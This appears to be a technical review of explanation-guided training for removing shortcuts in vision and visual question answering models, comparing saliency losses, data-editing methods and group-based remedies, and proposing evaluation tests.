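Some explanation methods are harder to manipulate than others. SmoothGrad averages the input gradients of many noisy copies of an image, and manipulating its maps convincingly lowered top-five accuracy by about ten percentage points, compared with about one for the other methods. In a review of this literature for the Alignment Forum, Quintin Pope proposes a way to measure how well a method resists manipulation. A developer would annotate every feature that could help with a task, then penalise saliency on all of them until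 the maps showed almost none. The network could then stay accurate only by using features that the maps miss, so a larger fall in accuracy would indicate a more robust explanation method.

Heo, Joo and Moon's masks marked regions with little useful evidence, so a network had to produce false maps to stay accurate. In explanation supervision, the mask normally marks the object, so a network can reduce the loss either by producing a false map or by using the object more. Heo, Joo and Moon's experiment shows that training can make the map misrepresent the network's behaviour, but not how often this happens when the guidance is sensible.

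### Random guidance in visual question answering

One way to test whether human guidance matters is to replace it with nonsense. *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA* (Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan, 2020) did this for visual question answering, where a network answers questions about pictures. Such networks often rely on the question alone. If most bananas in the training set are yellow, for example, a network can answer "yellow" without using the picture. The VQA-CPv2 dataset exposes this problem by making different answers common in training and testing.

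Researchers had reported gains of eight to ten points on this dataset from two explanation losses, HINT and self-critical reasoning (SCR). HINT, which Friedrich and colleagues later applied to digits and clothing, penalises a network if its gradients rank image regions differently from how people rank them. SCR penalises it if an unimportant region influences the correct answer more than an important one does, or if the most influential region supports a wrong answer more strongly than the correct one.

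Shrestha and colleagues repeated the training with reversed importance scores, which direct the network to regions people consider irrelevant, and with random scores. The table shows test accuracy averaged over five runs.

| Guidance | HINT | SCR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.1% | 40.1% |
| Human scores | 48.2% | 49.1% |
| Reversed scores | 48.0% | 49.2% |
| Random scores, fixed | 48.1% | 49.1% |
| Random scores, new in every pass | 48.1% | 49.2% |

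No difference between the kinds of guidance was statistically significant. Networks with human guidance and those with nonsensical guidance were also both right or both wrong on about 90% of the questions. Human guidance improved the explanations slightly, but even with HINT, the most influential region was among the three most relevant for only 30% of correct answers.

Shrestha and colleagues conclude that the losses work by making the network forget which answers are common. Accuracy on the training set fell from 84.0% to 73.9% with HINT and human scores. On VQAv2, a dataset where common answers stay the same, validation accuracy fell from 64.4% to 61.3%. To test this explanation, they replaced the saliency term with a loss that pushes the score of every answer towards zero, including the correct one:

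total loss = BCE(p, correct answers) + BCE(p, 0)

BCE is binary cross-entropy, which treats each possible answer as a separate yes-or-no decision. For a correct answer with probability p, the two terms add up to −log p − log(1 − p), which is smallest at p = 0.5. Training therefore pushes the network towards low confidence even when it is right. Applying the extra term to just 1% of the training set gave a test accuracy of 48.9%, as good as the accuracy with either explanation loss.

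Pope's alternative explanation is that random saliency labels limit the size of the network's gradients, which makes its output vary more smoothly with its inputs. The experiment with the zero term shows that the gain doesn't require a saliency penalty, but it doesn't rule out smoothing, because a network that gives less confident answers may also respond less sharply to its inputs. Under either explanation, the gain would not depend on where people look.

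*Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA* (2024) attributes the result to flawed guidance instead. These methods assume that the network's visual features contain the object a person marked, but nobody had checked this properly, and the resulting cues could be badly mismatched. If the "human" scores were often wrong, their failure to beat random scores is weaker evidence of what accurate guidance could do.

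### Better maps without better diagnosis

Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019), in *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, expected better saliency maps and better predictions to go together in medical images. They built two chest X-ray tasks in which a shortcut's correlation with the label reverses between training and testing.

For enlarged hearts, 90% of the diseased training images came from one imaging centre, while 90% of the diseased test images came from another. The mask was a circle that excluded the edges of the picture. For pneumonia, the shortcut was the direction from which the X-ray was taken, and the masks were boxes around the signs of disease.

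They compared ordinary training with five alternatives:

- The gradient penalty from *Right for the Right Reasons*.
- GradMask, which penalises the gradient of the difference between the two class scores outside the mask.
- ActDiff, which compares the network's internal values for an image and for a copy with the pixels outside the mask shuffled, and penalises the distance between them.
- An adversarial version, which trains a second network to tell these two sets of internal values apart and trains the classifier to prevent it.
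- Masked training, which uses only the shuffled copies.

The table gives the AUC on the test images, then the intersection over union of the input-gradient map and the mask. An AUC below 0.5 means the network tends to rank healthy patients above sick ones.

| Training | Enlarged heart | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.70, 0.40 | 0.20, 0.10 |
| Gradient penalty | 0.57, 0.38 | 0.21, 0.11 |
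| GradMask | 0.74, 0.57 | 0.49, 0.17 |
| ActDiff | 0.73, 0.62 | 0.68, 0.08 |
| Adversarial | 0.68, 0.36 | 0.62, 0.10 |
| Masked | 0.77, 0.38 | 0.56, 0.07 |

GradMask and ActDiff improved both AUC and saliency maps for enlarged hearts. For pneumonia, a developer who chose a network by its maps would have picked GradMask, which diagnosed no better than guessing. ActDiff had the best AUC, but its maps were slightly worse than those from ordinary training. With two other saliency methods, its overlap was about half that of ordinary training.

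A saliency map can also make a network look worse than it is, because highlighting in the wrong place does not prove that the network learned a shortcut there. In masked training, the training images never included an intact region outside the mask, yet the network's maps for whole X-rays often highlighted the shoulders. Viviano and colleagues suggest that filters learned inside the mask also respond to similar patterns outside it.

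By contrast, maps and accuracy improved together on a synthetic task in which the network had to count crosses and the shortcut was a box in one corner. The results may differ because the box has a definite position, whereas X-rays from two imaging centres can differ everywhere, including inside the mask.

The methods also reduced performance when there was no shortcut to correct. ActDiff lowered the AUC from 0.93 to 0.63 for enlarged hearts and from 0.76 to 0.60 for pneumonia on versions of the X-ray tasks in which disease was not linked to centre or view. Viviano and colleagues caution that they used small datasets with large shifts between training and testing. They also tuned the methods on validation images in which the shortcut was already reversed.

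### VisFIS and its four objectives

*VISFIS* (Ying, Hase and Bansal, 2022) returned to visual question answering and found that human guidance could work better than random guidance. It adds four objectives to the usual classification loss. The image xₑ keeps only the set e of regions that a person marked as important, xᵤ keeps only the remaining regions u, and a constant replaces whatever is missing.

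| Objective | Loss | Effect on a waterbird classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | Cross-entropy(f(xₑ), y) | The bird alone should give the right label |
| Uncertainty | KL(uniform, f(xᵤ)) | The lake alone should give equal probabilities |
| Invariance | Sum of absolute saliency on u | The map should be empty on the lake |
| Alignment | 1 − cosine similarity of map and human scores | The map should match the bird |

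KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. Sufficiency and uncertainty don't use a saliency map. They change the images and train on the network's answers, so a network can't satisfy them by changing its map. Invariance and alignment are ordinary explanation losses. VisFIS uses the plain input gradient for both, which worked better than more elaborate explanation methods.

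Ying and colleagues created test sets with shifted answer frequencies for three collections of questions. The first figure in the table is accuracy on questions like those in training, and the second is accuracy after the shift. CLEVR-XAI contains computer-generated scenes, and the other two contain photographs.

| Training | CLEVR-XAI | GQA | VQA-HAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 71.4%, 36.8% | 51.8%, 31.8% | 37.5%, 28.8% |
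| VisFIS, human guidance | 72.8%, 43.8% | 54.8%, 34.9% | 38.8%, 31.2% |
| VisFIS, random guidance | 69.7%, 33.3% | 49.8%, 29.9% | 37.2%, 27.5% |

Random guidance made the network worse in every column, so the content of the human guidance must account for the gain. In the earlier results, the same test found no gain that depended on the content. When Ying and colleagues trained networks with HINT and SCR, neither method improved significantly on the best training without guidance.

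During training, removing the regions that people considered unimportant raised accuracy after the shift on CLEVR-XAI by 4.1 points. Part of this gain was a general effect of removing regions, since removing random ones raised accuracy by 2.3 points. Alignment alone raised it by 4.8 points, and all four objectives together raised it by 7.0.

The full method, VisFIS, did not make the network's maps more plausible. The rank correlation between the network's importance scores and the human ones fell from 0.29 without guidance to 0.23 with VisFIS, although alignment alone raised it to 0.37. The network whose explanations most resembled people's was not the most accurate.

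Ying and colleagues explain this in terms of faithfulness, which is how well an explanation identifies the regions that affected the answer. They measured it for four million predictions on CLEVR-XAI. Among the most faithful explanations, the chance of a correct answer rose from about 12.5% for the least plausible to about 90% for the most plausible. Among unfaithful explanations, plausibility had almost no relation to accuracy. They argue that guidance helps by making faithful explanations more plausible.

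This evidence is a correlation, as they acknowledge. An easy question could make the answer correct and the explanation both faithful and plausible, without any of these properties causing the others. The finding does show why plausibility alone is a poor measure of success, since plausibility is informative only when an explanation reflects what the network uses.

### Three kinds of shortcut

Dembinsky and colleagues tested the four VisFIS objectives separately on image classifiers, with shortcuts that they could control. They pasted items of clothing from Fashion-MNIST onto small photographs from CIFAR-10, and the network had to recognise the clothing. Each dataset contained one of three shortcuts:

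- A coloured square in the upper left corner.
- A type of background photograph that usually accompanied one type of clothing.
- A colour cast over the whole image.

The shortcut matched the label in 50%, 80% or 95% of the training images. They trained a ResNet-18 from scratch and a pretrained vision transformer, ViT-B/16, with five strengths of each objective and five random starts per strength. They then tested whether accuracy improved when the shortcut was random, whether the network relied more on the clothing, and whether its maps became more plausible and more faithful.

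The sufficiency objective improved accuracy the most, with average gains of up to 4.8 percentage points on images with random shortcuts. Invariance and alignment, which act on the saliency map, improved it by at most 1.6 points on average. Gains were largest where the shortcut had matched 95% of the labels, and negligible where there was no shortcut. They often came with lower accuracy on images that kept the original shortcut, as one would expect if the network relied on it less.

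Dembinsky and colleagues compared each network's accuracy on the clothing against a plain background with its accuracy on the shortcut without the clothing. The difference indicates whether the network relies more on the clothing or the shortcut. An unguided ResNet-18 relied mainly on the coloured square, even when the square matched only half of the labels. Sufficiency shifted reliance towards the clothing when the shortcut was a square or a strongly correlated background.

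This test favours sufficiency, which also trains the network on pictures of clothing on a plain background. Accuracy on images with random shortcuts doesn't have this bias, because those images have full backgrounds. Together, the two results are good evidence that the network's behaviour changed.

The ranking reversed for plausibility. Invariance and alignment raised the share of saliency on the clothing by up to 14 points on average, while sufficiency raised it only modestly. Dembinsky and colleagues checked this with six explanation methods. The improvement was clearest for the three based on gradients, the same signal used in training, and weaker and less consistent for the three that measure how the output changes when the image is altered.

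For faithfulness, they removed pixels in two orders, most important first and least important first. If a map is faithful, the prediction should change early in the first case and late in the second. Their score is

Σᵢ (Lᵢ − Mᵢ) · ((n − i + 1)/n)³

where n is the number of steps. Mᵢ is 1 if the original prediction survives step i with the most important pixels removed first, and 0 if it doesn't. Lᵢ is the same for the least important pixels first. The cubed factor gives most of the weight to the early steps.

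No objective reliably improved the faithfulness score. With backgrounds that matched 95% of the labels, the sufficiency objective made the ResNet-18 more accurate on images with random shortcuts and more reliant on the clothing, yet faithfulness fell for all six explanation methods. With the coloured square, using all four objectives together improved accuracy, reliance on the clothing and plausibility, but faithfulness again fell. Dembinsky and colleagues suggest that the maps shifted towards the clothing more than the network's behaviour did. The unguided network's maps could score well simply because they highlighted the square it was using.

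They interpret the results through Goodhart's law, that a measure becomes less informative once people optimise it directly. Agreement with a human mask may be a reasonable sign of good reasoning in an ordinary network, but after a network has been trained on that agreement, it mainly shows that the training worked as specified.

### Why masking fails against colour casts

Sufficiency works by removing the shortcut from the training image. If the image shows only a shirt on a plain background, the network can't learn from a square in the corner or from the scenery, so it has to use the shirt to reduce the loss.

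Removing the background does not remove a colour cast. The shirt keeps its tint, so the tint still predicts the label in the foreground-only image. Sufficiency then adds a second set of training examples with the same shortcut, so its gains for colour casts were weaker and less systematic.

Losses on the saliency map don't solve the problem either, because a mask that lets the network use the shirt also lets it use the shirt's tint. Invariance and alignment came closer to being sufficient on colour casts, but their gains were small.

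The study used only synthetic images, and real shortcuts may be harder to separate from the evidence or less clearly visible. Both losses on the map used the plain input gradient during training, so another explanation method might have changed behaviour more. Dembinsky and colleagues combined the objectives at the strengths that had worked best individually, which may understate what the combination can do. They also chose each strength using images with random shortcuts, which developers often lack.

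The results also differ from those of VisFIS, in which alignment improved slightly more than sufficiency did. One possible reason is that the question-answering networks received a list of detected objects instead of pixels. A gradient with respect to a whole object may be a better guide to what a network uses than thousands of gradients with respect to single pixels.

### Remedies that use no explanations

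If changing the training images works better than changing the explanation map, a developer might not need explanations. Several methods for removing shortcuts don't compute them, but these methods have their own requirements, which a comparison has to take into account.

Sagawa and colleagues' worst-group training requires a background label for every training image. Deep feature reweighting, or last-layer retraining, requires these labels only for a smaller set. The developer trains a network normally, freezes everything except the last linear layer, and retrains that layer on images in which each bird type appears equally often on land and on water. This works if the frozen layers still encode the bird's features, because the retrained layer can then give them more weight and the background's features less.

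*Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (Roder and Schweighofer, 2026) uses human guidance to make new images. In 287 training images, somebody marks which cells of a 16 by 16 grid contain the bird. A small network learns from these to find the bird in all the other images. The method then cuts out every bird, fills the holes in the backgrounds, and pastes each bird onto randomly chosen backgrounds.

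They also tested a method by Chang, Adam and Goldenberg (2021), which trains on images with either the bird or the background replaced and requires an exact outline of every bird. The table shows worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds for a pretrained ResNet-50. In the last column, the training set contained no waterbirds on land or landbirds on water.

| Training | Extra information | All combinations | Rare combinations missing |
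|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | None | 74.9% | 33.4% |
| Worst-group training | Group label for every training image | 82.2% | 27.6% |
| Last-layer retraining | Group labels for a balanced set | 90.7% | 15.1% |
| Chang and colleagues | Exact outline of every bird | 85.7% | 79.1% |
| Background swapping | Rough outlines of 287 birds | Over 92.7% | 92.2% |

Worst-group training and last-layer retraining fail without examples that break the shortcut, but background swapping creates them. On a similar dataset with no rare combinations, the best ordinary network that Rao and colleagues trained with their energy loss reached 56.1% accuracy in its worse group. The comparison isn't exact, because they had boxes for 1% of the images, while the developer here had rough outlines for about 6%. But the gap is large enough to suggest that masks help more when used to edit images than when used as targets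 for a saliency map.

Outlines that are too small reduce accuracy much more than outlines that are too large. When Roder and Schweighofer marked every grid cell that contained any part of a bird, accuracy hardly fell. When they marked only cells that lay entirely within the bird, it fell sharply, probably because pieces of the bird then stayed in the "background". The quality of the filling mattered less, since replacing the generated filling with scrambled pixels or the average colour lowered accuracy by only a few points.

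Telling a large model what to ignore doesn't remove the need for these methods. Roder and Schweighofer instructed Qwen3-VL, a vision-language model, to identify the birds and ignore the background. Without further training, its worst-group accuracy was 70.6%, lower than that of an ordinary ResNet-50 trained on all combinations of bird and background.

Other methods aim to work without group labels. Luo, Zhao and Liu (2026) developed SAGE, which is unrelated to Crum and Czajka's method of the same name. It uses CLIP to sort the images of each class into clusters, assuming that images with the same shortcut will fall in the same cluster. An image generator then produces more examples of the rare clusters, and the developer retrains the last layer on a balanced set of generated images. Worst-group accuracy rose from 73.2% to 89.5% on Waterbirds and from 44.6% to 85.7% on CelebA, where the task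 was to recognise blond hair and gender was the shortcut. Average accuracy on CelebA fell from 95.5% to 90.1%. The method depends on CLIP separating the images by the shortcut, which is likely if the shortcut is a lake but less certain if it is a faint trace left by a scanner.

Small differences between such scores mean little, because researchers choose their networks in different ways. Luo and colleagues quote 89.9% for worst-group training on Waterbirds, almost eight points more than Roder and Schweighofer measured. The lower figure is probably due to Roder and Schweighofer using ordinary validation accuracy to decide when to stop training, which doesn't show how well the network classifies the rare groups. Waterbirds is also an unusually favourable case for methods that learn from held-out data. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) notes that it was the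 only dataset in that study whose held-out images were distributed differently from the training images.

*Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025) lists three weaknesses of methods based on groups. It's often unclear where the group labels will come from. A few images can't represent the variety within a rare group, however much weight they receive. Each additional shortcut also divides the data into smaller groups.

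These weaknesses matter most when data are scarce. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) compared correction methods on small datasets with very strong shortcuts, including in the validation images. Methods based on explanations generally did better than worst-group training and last-layer retraining. The most consistent was counterfactual knowledge distillation, which uses an explanation method to generate altered images that would change the network's prediction. Like background swapping and sufficiency, it changes the training data, in this case by adding the altered images. Bender helped develop this method, so an independent comparison would be valuable.

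Delzer and Bender found that most of the methods they tested had similar practical problems. People often can't label the groups by hand, and a tool that infers groups from saliency maps worked poorly for complex features and very rare groups. The validation set also had too few rare images to choose reliably between settings.

Methods that use group labels have one advantage over masks, which is that they don't require the shortcut to have a location. Somebody who knows which images have a colour cast can balance the groups, even though nobody could cut the cast out of the picture. Swapping backgrounds would leave the tint on every pasted object.

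### Tests for a claim of success

A paper that claims to have changed what a network relies on should report the network's accuracy on images where the shortcut no longer predicts the label. Indirect measures are a poor substitute. When Ying and colleagues used measurements on ordinary test images to predict accuracy after a shift, ordinary accuracy alone had a correlation of 0.86 with the result. Adding three measures of good reasoning, including accuracy with only the important regions visible, didn't improve the prediction. Developers should also choose λ without using the shifted images. Shrestha and colleagues recommend reporting training accuracy as well, since a large drop suggests that the loss is merely hindering the network's learning.

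A second test removes the shortcut from individual images and measures how the output changes. For the skin-lesion classifier, this would mean comparing the same lesion with and without a coloured patch. Pasting the patch onto images of malignant lesions would show whether it can make the classifier miss a cancer. Any pasted object looks unusual, so the experiment needs a control, such as a patch in a colour that never appeared in training. It should also use more than one way of filling the area left by a removed patch, because the choice can change the result greatly, as it did for the diseased leaves.

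To measure how much of a gain depends on what people marked, the developer can train with the same loss but meaningless masks, tuning λ again so that the comparison is fair. HINT and SCR fail this random-guidance test in visual question answering, and CDEP fails it on decoy digits, but VisFIS passes it. Swapping masks between images is a weaker control than using random regions if most objects are in the centre, because a swapped mask may still cover much of the right object.

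Finally, the maps should improve under an explanation method that was not used in training. This method should work on a different principle, since a loss on input gradients also tends to improve other gradient-based maps. A method that covers parts of the image is a better check on such a loss. In Heo, Joo and Moon's experiment, checking with relevance propagation would have exposed nearly all the false Grad-CAM maps. Grad-CAM was a less reliable check on relevance maps. When they trained networks to shift the centre of the relevance maps, between 50% and 67% of the Grad-CAM maps shifted too.
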